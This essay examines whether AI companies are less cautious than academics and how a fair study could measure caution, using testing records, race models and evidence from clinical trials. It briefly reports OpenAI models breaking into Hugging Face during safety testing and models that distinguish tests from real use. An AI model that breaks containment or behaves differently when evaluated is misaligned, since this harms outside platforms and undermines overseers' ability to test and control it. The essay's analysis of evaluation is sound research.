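# Are AI companies such as Google and Amazon less cautious than academic researchers, and how could we tell?

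## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Private companies build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that the public uses, including chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Universities train many of the people who build it and still publish much of the research. Many people believe that companies such as Google and Amazon, which have to make money and keep up with rivals, build and release AI with less testing and care than academic scientists would.

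The most direct statement of this view is *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, from the Brookings Institution, a policy institute in Washington. It argues that academic institutions often put the public interest and the advance of knowledge ahead of profit, and that this ethos can lead to AI "more attuned to societal needs and ethical considerations". It includes a good deal of data on money, staff and computing power, but none on testing.

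Other versions of the claim don't mention universities. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describes a race for market dominance that has replaced cautious development. Jan Leike, who helped lead an OpenAI team working on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing resources, according to Lawfare, and Leike complained of having to struggle for them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies. They scored lowest on existential safety, which includes keeping very capable systems under human control, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

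These complaints are serious, and Leike's comes from inside OpenAI. But he judged the company against its own promise, and the institute judged companies against what its panel thinks the danger requires. Neither assessed a university in the same way.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor who left Google in 2023, has offered both a version of the claim and a reason to doubt it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying that short-term profits drive research for the companies' owners. Hinton added that researchers work on problems that make them curious and do not start from the future of humanity. If that is right, moving the same researchers to a university would remove the profit motive but would not give them a motive to be cautious.

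One argument that companies are not less cautious is that they have more of the computing power, specialists and system access needed to test large AI systems. According to Brookings, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) criticize how little industry publishes on responsible AI but accept that AI firms have the resources, talent and capability to examine their own systems. A large company also has more to lose from a lawsuit or a scandal than an academic laboratory does.

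Concern for its reputation held Google back from releasing its chatbot, LaMDA, for a while. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, Google employees asked their leaders whether the company had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo's account of the meeting gives the reasoning that a start-up has little to lose, while a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's existing products. By the start of February, Fortune (2023) was describing a memo that asked one of Google's AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Competition had begun to weaken Google's concern for its reputation within about two months. OpenAI released its chatbot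 while Google withheld its own, which makes it harder to generalize about how cautious companies are.

Universities have pressures of their own. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, most of them university researchers, argue in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that voluntary risk checks on biology models will not be enough. They cite "academic pressure to publish quickly", model builders' lack of biosecurity expertise, and the absence of a standard way to evaluate the risk.

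### Four claims in one

Caution, as a thing one could try to measure, is the effort a developer puts into finding and preventing harm before and after release, judged against how much harm the system could do. A model that sorts photographs of galaxies needs very little of it. "Companies are less cautious" then turns out to bundle together at least four claims:

- Companies test less. They put less effort into looking for dangerous, unfair or unreliable behaviour.
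- Companies publish less about their tests, so outsiders cannot check what they did.
- Companies release sooner, leaving less time between finishing a system and opening it to users.
- Companies cause more harm, through the systems they build and the way they handle them.

Someone could believe any one of these claims and reject the rest. Public trust, which surveys measure, is separate from all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This happened during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Someone counting harms would mark this against OpenAI, but someone counting tests would give it credit for testing before release, at least until they asked how well it had contained the test.

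In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, industry participants described relying heavily on internal evaluations that companies rarely share. An outsider who counts published tests will therefore undercount the tests companies run, by an unknown amount. When a company publishes no safety tests, or a university paper mentions none, that is weak evidence that none were run.

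### From training data to monitoring

A model is the computer program at the core of an AI system that takes an input, such as a question or an image, and produces an output. Engineers develop its behaviour by running it on a very large number of examples, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration, release and monitoring. These stages overlap in practice.

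Developers can start taking precautions while they collect and clean the training data, by removing private information and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model then learns broad patterns from this data. For a large model, this uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training adapts the resulting "base model" to its intended use, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Much of the testing is therefore indistinguishable from building the product, which makes the amount of testing hard to measure even from inside a company.

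The pre-release tests relevant to caution are checks for dangerous, unfair or unreliable behaviour that a developer makes before opening a system to users. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and they can adapt their attacks to what they find. Evaluation is first-party when the developer's own staff do it and third-party when outsiders do. A developer may also carry out a risk assessment, which need not involve running the model. For example, the developer might work through how someone could misuse the model, or consult biosecurity experts before deciding on release.

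None of these methods gives conclusive results. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little access or few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave after release. Some models now distinguish tests from real use. So a developer could run many tests and still learn less about its system than we might expect.

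Most leading developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have written safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Amazon's covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. If a model reaches the threshold for any of these abilities, Amazon commits not to deploy it publicly without appropriate measures to reduce the risk. Google's framework covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, which is when a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. These commitments are still largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

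Before release, developers combine the model with other software to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and content filters. The filters are a safeguard, which is any measure that limits harmful use. Other safeguards include restricting who can use the system and removing dangerous material from the training data.

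A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own computers and letting people use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, block accounts, and change or withdraw the model. It can instead release the model with open weights, which means publishing the learned parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. This greatly helps researchers with small budgets, but it also makes safeguards easier to remove, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

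A team that included Stanford researchers built Evo, a model of DNA sequences. As a safeguard, they left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the large group of organisms that includes humans. They then published the weights, which Bloomfield and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Evo, describe as the norm in academia. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data about viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, so the work only demonstrated the risk. Still, the openness that makes academic research easier to check had also made this safeguard easy to undo.

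Around the time of release, developers commonly publish a model card or system card, a document that describes the model's uses, limits and test results. The quality of this disclosure can differ from the quality of the testing behind it. After release, developers monitor the model by gathering user feedback, tracking failures and issuing fixes. A group that has put open weights online can do much less of this, because other people run the model on machines the group cannot see. Companies sometimes use new models internally before any public release, so a system could do damage before its release date.

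### Who counts as academic, and who builds what

Some university groups build and release models, so they face the same decisions as company developers about what to test, what to withhold and when to publish. Other academics only study systems that somebody else has built. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, is an audit by outside researchers of whether AI models follow written specifications of how they should behave. The paper's checklist includes a question about safeguards for responsible release. The researchers answered that it did not apply, because the audit's data could do no more harm than direct access to the models. That answer is fair, and it shows why auditors are a poor comparison group for Google or Amazon, since they have no model that they could release too early.

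A good deal of AI research involves both companies and academics. At the ten leading AI conferences, 38% of papers in 2020 had co-authors from industry, up from 22% in 2000, according to Brookings. David Evan Harris, of the University of California, Berkeley, advises readers of such papers to scrutinise the company's motives for contributing, and warns in CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?* that companies can steer which topics get attention even without censoring anything. Joint work can also embarrass industry, as it did in 2018 when Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial biases. The MIT project behind the Brookings analysis discloses grants from Accenture, Microsoft and IBM, so the people making the case for academic independence also have some industry funding.

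Companies now build nearly all general-purpose AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, collaborations between industry and universities produced five, and academia alone produced one. The list is hand-picked rather than complete, and a model can qualify by having over a million monthly users or costing more than $1 million to train, which favours companies. But the imbalance is too large for the selection rules to explain much of it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few university groups have budgets close to that.

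In other sciences, universities and companies have found a way to share the work. In pharmaceuticals, universities can identify new drug targets at a reasonable cost and companies can pay for clinical trials, as the MIT researcher Neil Thompson points out in Eastwood's *Study*. Thompson thinks AI work can't be divided this way, because each new version of something like ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model. Basic research and product development are also very closely linked in AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost immediately.

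The pattern is different for specialised scientific models. Epoch AI, the research organisation that also compiled the data behind Stanford HAI's count, found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented AI models in biology. Companies account for a much larger share of the best-known ones, partly because Epoch AI's biology database includes general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2. Outsiders can see little of what drug and biotechnology firms build for their own use.

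## What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison needs measures that apply equally to a company and a university group. Six would cover most of what people mean by caution:

- whether the developer tested for risks before release
- how much time and access outside testers had
- what share of the results the developer published
- whether results ever delayed, limited or stopped a release
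- how quickly the developer found and fixed faults afterwards
- how much harm the system did per use

### Where a researcher would look

To compare pre-release testing, a researcher would have to define what counts as testing. One reasonable definition requires a dated record showing that, before release, the developer checked the version users received for a named harm. The version matters because a model can change substantially in the last few weeks before release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI tests, includes questions about whether developers tested earlier versions without reporting it and whether the reported results come from a version other than the released one. Even with a good definition, an afternoon with a public benchmark and three months of red-teaming could both count as testing, so the researcher should also record the staff time and computing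 power used.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between outside testers' access to a model, the information they have about it, and the time they get. A tester with "black-box" access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A tester with "white-box" access can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it, which sometimes brings out dangerous abilities that questioning misses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed.

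Outsiders can collect much of this information, partly by asking the companies. The Future of Life Institute compared companies on their models from 2025. xAI told the institute that it had given testers more than five weeks with a version that had no safety training, but it did not name the testers. OpenAI named nine testing groups, none of which had more than three weeks of continuous access. On length of access alone, xAI ranks above OpenAI, but nobody outside xAI can check its answer. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba read "not mentioned", so it is unclear whether any outside testing took place.

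Outsiders usually can't calculate what share of its test results an organization publishes, because they see only the published ones. Even when the total is known, the share can mislead. A group that ran four tests and published all four has a share of 100%, while a company that ran 200 and published 50 has a share of only 25%, although it has told the public a lot more. A fair comparison therefore has to report the number of tests along with the share.

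Whether a result ever changed a release is probably the most informative of the six measures, because a developer that acts on a bad result has to give something up. The evidence would be internal decision records, ideally with a threshold that the developer wrote down before seeing the result. Some evidence is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that several companies indicated they had needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. But a developer that never delayed a release may have ignored its tests or built models that passed them. A study that starts from a list of releases would also miss the most cautious decisions, which are those to stop a model altogether. It should therefore include finished models that developers held back, where researchers can find out about them.

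Speed of repair depends on how long it takes somebody to find a fault after release, and how long a fix takes to reach users after the first credible report. Many more people come across faults in a popular product, so the first measure will tend to favour large companies whether or not they monitor well. The second is a better guide to the developer's own effort. Nobody can recall open weights, so a fix may never reach all their users.

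Measuring harm per use would correct for scale, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more accidents than a research model with a few hundred. Calculating it requires a count of harms, weighted by severity, and a count of uses, but Wan and colleagues found that usage data is among the things companies disclose least. Some harms also can't sensibly be divided by a number of uses. For example, no customer was using OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

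### Caution relative to the stakes

We can't tell much from these numbers without knowing how much harm the system could do. Suppose that another week of testing lowers the chance of some harm by one percentage point. If the harm would cost $100,000, the week prevents $1,000 of damage on average, which might not cover the tester's salary. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the same week prevents $10 million of damage on average. A company that skips the week for a frontier model is therefore making a very different decision from a university group that skips it for a small model. One developer could run fifty times as many tests as another and still be less cautious, if its system could do far more harm.

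Nobody knows how much a week of testing lowers the risk, and the sum above leaves out whatever users lose by waiting. The sum still justifies sorting releases into rough risk tiers. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest matching access to the release: black-box testing may suffice for a minor update, while the deepest access is reserved for cases such as a step-change in capabilities.

The developer shouldn't choose its own model's tier. A group that never looked for dangerous abilities has no evidence of any, so it would tend to place its model in the low tier, where skipping tests looks reasonable. Independent graders could assign the tier based on the model's field, its training data, the computing power behind it and the tools it can use.

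Graders should rate the risk each system would have posed without safeguards. If they rated Evo as low-risk because its builders left some virus genomes out of the training data, the study would undercount the caution it is meant to measure. The same would happen if they lowered a system's risk rating because its builders kept the weights private.

### How a raw comparison can come out backwards

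Here is an invented example, with 100 releases from each side.

| | High-risk releases tested | Low-risk releases tested | All releases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 63 of 90 (70%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| Universities | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Universities test more than companies within each risk tier, by ten percentage points, even though companies have a much higher overall testing rate. This happens because both sides test high-risk systems much more often than low-risk ones, and companies in this example mostly release high-risk systems. The companies' 64% therefore reflects the kind of systems they release more than how careful they are. If each side had released 50 systems of each kind and kept its own testing rate for each, companies would have tested 40% of their systems and universities 50%.

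Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third factor, here the risk of the system, is correlated with both the type of developer and the amount of testing. When splitting the data by that factor reverses the comparison, as it does here, they call it Simpson's paradox.

Because companies build nearly all frontier models, a raw count of safety tests will probably make them look more cautious than they are, and a raw count of accidents will probably make them look less cautious.

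Splitting the data removes the bias from the mix of systems, but it leaves small groups in which a single release can change the answer. A real study would have the same problem. In the example, only ten of the universities' releases are high-risk, and only ten of the companies' are low-risk. If the universities had tested one fewer of their ten, and the companies one more of theirs, both gaps would vanish.

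### Designing the study

Medicine already has a comparison between companies and universities that gets several of these things right. The European Commission requires drug trial sponsors to post results on a public register within 12 months of completing a trial. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined all 7,274 trials on the register whose results were clearly due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for non-commercial sponsors. Universities had the lowest rates among the larger sponsors.

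Sponsors that ran many trials also reported far more often, so experience or administrative staff might have explained the gap. But the gap remained very large after the team adjusted for the number of trials each sponsor ran, the trial's phase and other features. It also seems to persist. In *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*, a study of trials on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov up to 2025, the shares before any adjustment were 48% for industry and 4% for everyone else.

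These figures measure reporting, not how carefully anyone treated the patients. The method is worth copying because the register lists a trial whether or not the sponsor reports on it, so a missing report counts as a failure to report. Even so, 29.4% of the trials marked as finished had no completion date, so the team couldn't tell whether their results were due.

AI has no such register. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had to assemble their own list of 186 model releases from leaderboards, a model-sharing site and earlier reports, and they acknowledge that this favoured well-known models. Researchers studying caution should write their rule for inclusion before anyone looks at test records. The rule might include every model in certain fields that developers announced, published or posted for download within a two-year window. Without such a rule,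 researchers will tend to pick the companies they have read about and the universities they admire.

A fair comparison would then match each university release with a company release from the same risk tier and roughly the same year. The year matters because the available tests and the expectations around them change quickly. Failing to test whether a model could help with biological weapons is weaker evidence of a lack of caution in 2022 than in 2026.

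The graders should not know who built the system. Reuel and colleagues scored each release from 0 (no reported evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation reported in enough detail to understand it). Two people independently graded a subset of 390 items, and a lead author settled disagreements. This limits individual error but not a prejudice all the graders share. Some members of the research coalition had also worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

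Evidence from medicine suggests that what graders know can affect their judgments. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of earlier research, found that trials probably overestimate a treatment's benefits when assessors know which treatment a patient received. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found this bias for subjective outcomes, but it was negligible in studies that pooled subjective and objective outcomes. Hiding the developer's name would therefore matter more when graders judge the quality of a test than when they check that a dated test exists. Hiding the name will not always work, since a specialist may recognise Google's model from a technical detail. The researchers could ask graders to guess the developer and publish how often they were right.

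### Unpublished records

Developers choose what to publish, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies leave out environmental data because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

Researchers can use drug regulators' files to measure how much this kind of selection can distort a literature. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever their results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files on four newer antidepressants with the journal articles. All 15 trials that the FDA judged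 positive had appeared in journals in a form consistent with the agency's view, but only 7 of the 15 negative trials had. The others never appeared, or appeared in a way that made them look positive. For older antidepressants, companies faithfully reported 11% of negative trials in journals.

Someone who read only the journals could not have worked out any of this. AI safety tests differ from drug trials, and the distortion may be larger or smaller, but the same motive is present. Researchers therefore need unpublished internal test reports, records of the decisions that followed and, if possible, interviews with staff.

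Brundage and colleagues propose audits with this sort of access and rank them by how far the auditor has to trust the company. At the highest of the four levels, auditors could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. In current practice, auditors can get very little access. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is much weaker evidence than the results themselves. For now, anyone doing such a study would have to trust some of what developers hand over.

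Universities should face the same request. In *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022) obtained universities' trial policies through freedom of information requests, which do not work on private companies. But a university group may have tested its model informally and kept no record, in which case even full access would undercount its testing.

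### What happens when developers know the score

A study that ranks developers will also change their behaviour. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to submit reports on 100 indicators, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Some of this was clarification, such as several companies' statements that they had not used human labour to create training data, which improved their disclosure without changing their practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although Wan and colleagues had revised the indicators and added new companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and the researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a low rank but see little reason to earn a high one.

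UK universities responded much more strongly to pressure. In early 2019, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to them about missing trial results and announced a public hearing. A public website was already tracking each university's record. Between October 2018 and June 2021, the average share of due results that 20 major universities had posted on the European register rose from 29% to 91%. But the letter covered only drug trials on that register. On ClinicalTrials.gov, which the letter did not mention, UK universities had posted results for 10.2% of their trials in October 2020.

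AI developers might respond by running whichever tests earn points. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this worry as "safetywashing", or disclosures that create an appearance of safety without improving it. One defence is to collect the records before announcing the measures. It is good practice to publish a study's plan in advance, but that would reveal the measures. Researchers can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that anyone can later use to confirm that the plan did not change.

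### How many releases the study would need

Suppose that one side tests 60% of its releases in a given tier and the other tests 40%. That would be a large difference, and most people would want a study to detect it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want at least an 80% chance of finding a real one, which they call 80% power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for the number needed in each group:

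n = ( 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.6 and 0.4, and p̄ is their average, 0.5. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The two terms inside the large brackets are about 1.386 and 0.582. The square of their sum is 3.87, and dividing by 0.2² gives 96.8, so the study needs 97 releases from companies and 97 from universities.

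The figure of 97 is close to a minimum. It rises to 130 if a quarter of the releases have no match or no usable records, and it roughly quadruples, to 388, if the difference is halved to 60% against 50%. Rare events require even larger samples. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives an example in which surgeons need 433 patients per group to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate. Rates might well be that low in a study of how often test results stopped a release.

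Releases from one developer also tend to resemble each other. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of industry's 87 notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Those 42 provide less evidence about companies in general than 42 models from separate firms would. Goldacre and colleagues checked for this problem by rerunning their analysis with one trial per sponsor.

Companies could probably supply 97 high-risk releases over a few years, but universities could not, because they produced only a handful of notable models in 2025, even counting joint work with companies. Going back to 2014 doesn't solve the problem, since the three most prolific universities, Tsinghua, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, produced 77 notable models between them over that period (26, 26 and 25). Many of those date from years when the best models could do far less harm than they can now.

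A study with ten matched releases on each side would have about a 14% chance of detecting a difference of 60% against 40%. It would have a reasonable chance only if the gap were closer to 80% against 20%. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the two sides differ.

Hickey and colleagues suggest several remedies for a sample that is too small, including pooling data with other centres and narrowing the population to reduce variation. Pooling wouldn't help here, because universities haven't built frontier models. Researchers could instead narrow the comparison to a field where companies and universities both release systems of similar risk. Biology is an obvious candidate, but universities dominate there, so company releases are likely to be too scarce.

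## Incentives and rules: reasons to expect more or less care

Until somebody runs such a study, incentives and laws can suggest what to expect. They are an imperfect guide, because people often resist incentives and companies sometimes break laws. But the usual case against companies is an argument about incentives, that they will cut corners because they have rivals and shareholders. Stating that argument precisely will help show how much of it is right.

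### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

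Suppose a team with a capability of 0.9 faces a rival with a capability of 0.6 that takes no precautions. The rival scores 0.6, so the leader wins only if it keeps its safety level below 0.3, which means accepting more than a 70% chance of disaster. If the same leader's rival is further behind, with a capability of only 0.1, the leader can raise its safety level to just under 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to just over 20%.

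A rival won't always abandon its precautions. In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the safety level is 0.3, as above. If e is 0.5, it rises to 0.6. To overtake the leader, the rival would then have to set its own safety level below 0.3, which gives it at best a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by undercutting. Halving the enmity therefore reduces the chance of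 disaster from 70% to 40%.

The number of teams also affects the chance of disaster. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, e is 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε. Winning is worth s, so the expected gain is ε × s. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins. With n teams, each wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε ÷ n. The gain and loss balance when s = 1/n. The chance of disaster, 1 − s, is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If capabilities range up to 2 instead, so that skill matters more relative to lowering safety, two teams will both choose total safety.

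These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show how competition could lead every team to take risks that none would take alone.

But profit isn't part of the model. A team could be a company, a university group or a government, and all that matters is how much it wants to be first. Credit in science may even be closer to winner-takes-all than the AI market is. Google can sell a chatbot after OpenAI has sold one, while a university group that publishes a discovery second may get very little for it. If the group cares only about credit, its e is close to 1, while a company that expects to keep half the benefits after losing has an e of about 0.5. With the numbers above, the group would run a 70% risk and the company a 40% risk.

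I chose those values of e to make a point, and I could easily have chosen others. A start-up that will go bankrupt if it loses might have a higher e than any professor. The disaster risked in a university race also tends to be smaller. Still, anyone who uses the race model to argue that companies are less cautious needs a separate reason to think that companies mind losing more than academics do.

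### Would anyone stop?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence of caution, because an executive risks nothing by promising to stop on a condition that nobody expects to hold. But they fit the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper that opens with them.

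In this model, each of two firms keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. Further progress raises profits but also raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same is true if firms aren't confident enough that their rivals are rational.

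Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity between teams (e) of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams learn their own capabilities. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A team that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to skimp on safety, while a team that knows a rival has stopped can stop more safely itself. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore do harm even where publishing decisions to halt development would help. Publishing those decisions also has a drawback in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a firm that can quickly detect a stop may wait for its rival to stop first.

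In their model, a firm would still take risks without any competition. A monopolist continues development as long as the percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk. For example, it would continue for another month if that would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of ending the business. It counts only its own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

### Lawsuits, reputations and customers

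Both models assume that a disaster hurts the developer that causes it and its rivals alike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes this point about the 2013 model, in which every firm gets zero after a disaster. Most harms from current AI are shared less evenly. If a company's chatbot leaks customers' data, that company faces the lawsuits and may lose customers to its rivals. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which the risk falls on the unsafe developer itself. Skipping precautions still saves time and money, but the developer may also suffer the consequences.

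Companies have much less reason to be careful about a catastrophe that would harm them and their rivals alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that firms may race no matter how large the catastrophe is, because they don't want to come second and because holding back doesn't protect a firm if its rival goes ahead and causes the same disaster. Incentives may therefore make companies reasonably careful about ordinary harms but much less careful about the worst ones.

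Liability has a similar weakness. Suppose a $20 million testing programme would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $100 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But a company with $10 billion can't pay out more than that, so the programme would save it only $10 million on average, half of what the programme costs. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit works better for harms that a company could afford to pay for, provided that victims can find out what happened and prove it.

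Concern for their reputation seems to make large companies more cautious, but not reliably. Google held back LaMDA for this reason until ChatGPT came out, which in the race model's terms gave Google its first close rival.

Business customers may have more influence than the public, because a bank or hospital can ask to see test results before it signs a contract. The race model leaves out this influence because it has no customers. However, buyers mainly worry about harm to themselves. A bank will ask whether the system leaks account details or gives wrong answers, but it has much less reason to ask whether the system could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

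The race model also assumes that safety work always slows teams down. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested to Armstrong that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. This is true of much reliability testing, since customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes their files. It's less true of tests for rare and dangerous abilities, which most customers would never notice.

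### What academics gain and lose

A university group has some good reasons to take more care than a company. It loses no sales while it waits for test results. If it finds a serious fault in its own model, it can publish the fault and get credit for a second paper, whereas a company that disclosed such a fault might lose customers.

On the other hand, a group with no product to protect also has little to lose when its model misbehaves. People at Google will have to deal with any harm its chatbot causes, but if a research model causes harm two years after publication, the student who built it may have left, and nobody may be responsible for maintaining it. A $50,000 red-teaming exercise would be a negligible expense for Google, but for a small laboratory it could equal a doctoral student's yearly stipend. And even when a delay loses no sales, researchers can lose credit if another group publishes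 first.

The norm of sharing probably matters more than any of these. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 and describes a field that expects researchers to promptly publish the software behind their papers. This norm is scientifically sound, because code serves much the same purpose as a biologist's lab notebook, and other researchers can check a claim about a model much more easily if they have the model.

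But the same habit leads researchers to put potentially dangerous software online with very little thought about who might use it. Reviewers judge papers on scientific merit, and authors have no right to stop anyone from using their ideas afterwards. This gives AI systems what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity" when they leave the laboratory, because people treat them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines.

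Two of the dissertation's three case studies of more restrictive sharing are about OpenAI models. OpenAI released its 2019 language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the least capable version. It then gave researchers and developers access to the larger GPT-3 through its own platform instead of publishing the weights. Both decisions look more careful than academic norms required, but OpenAI could also profit from GPT-3 by charging for access, so we can't tell from that decision alone how much the risk mattered. GPT-2 is somewhat stronger evidence of caution because OpenAI had no comparable product to sell.

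### Ethics review protects participants

The most familiar check on university research is ethics review. In the United States, a federal policy called the Common Rule requires a review board to approve most human-subject research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. The board checks that researchers minimise the risks to participants, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and, in most cases, that participants give informed consent. Many universities apply a similar process to research without federal funding. A company that takes no federal money can generally run experiments on its users without this review, although separate rules apply to areas such as medical products.

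When studying how people interact with AI, universities face a check that many companies don't, although some contested university experiments have passed or escaped it. The check does very little to limit building and releasing AI. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Training a model on DNA sequences from viruses involves no human subject, and training one on public text usually doesn't either.

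Under the rule, boards are also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research. If a university asked volunteers to try a model that helps design viruses, the board would consider whether the volunteers had consented and whether their data was secure, but it would not be supposed to consider whether someone might use the published results to start an epidemic. This limit is sensible for a board set up to protect participants, but it means that an ethics board's approval is almost no evidence that a model is safe to release.

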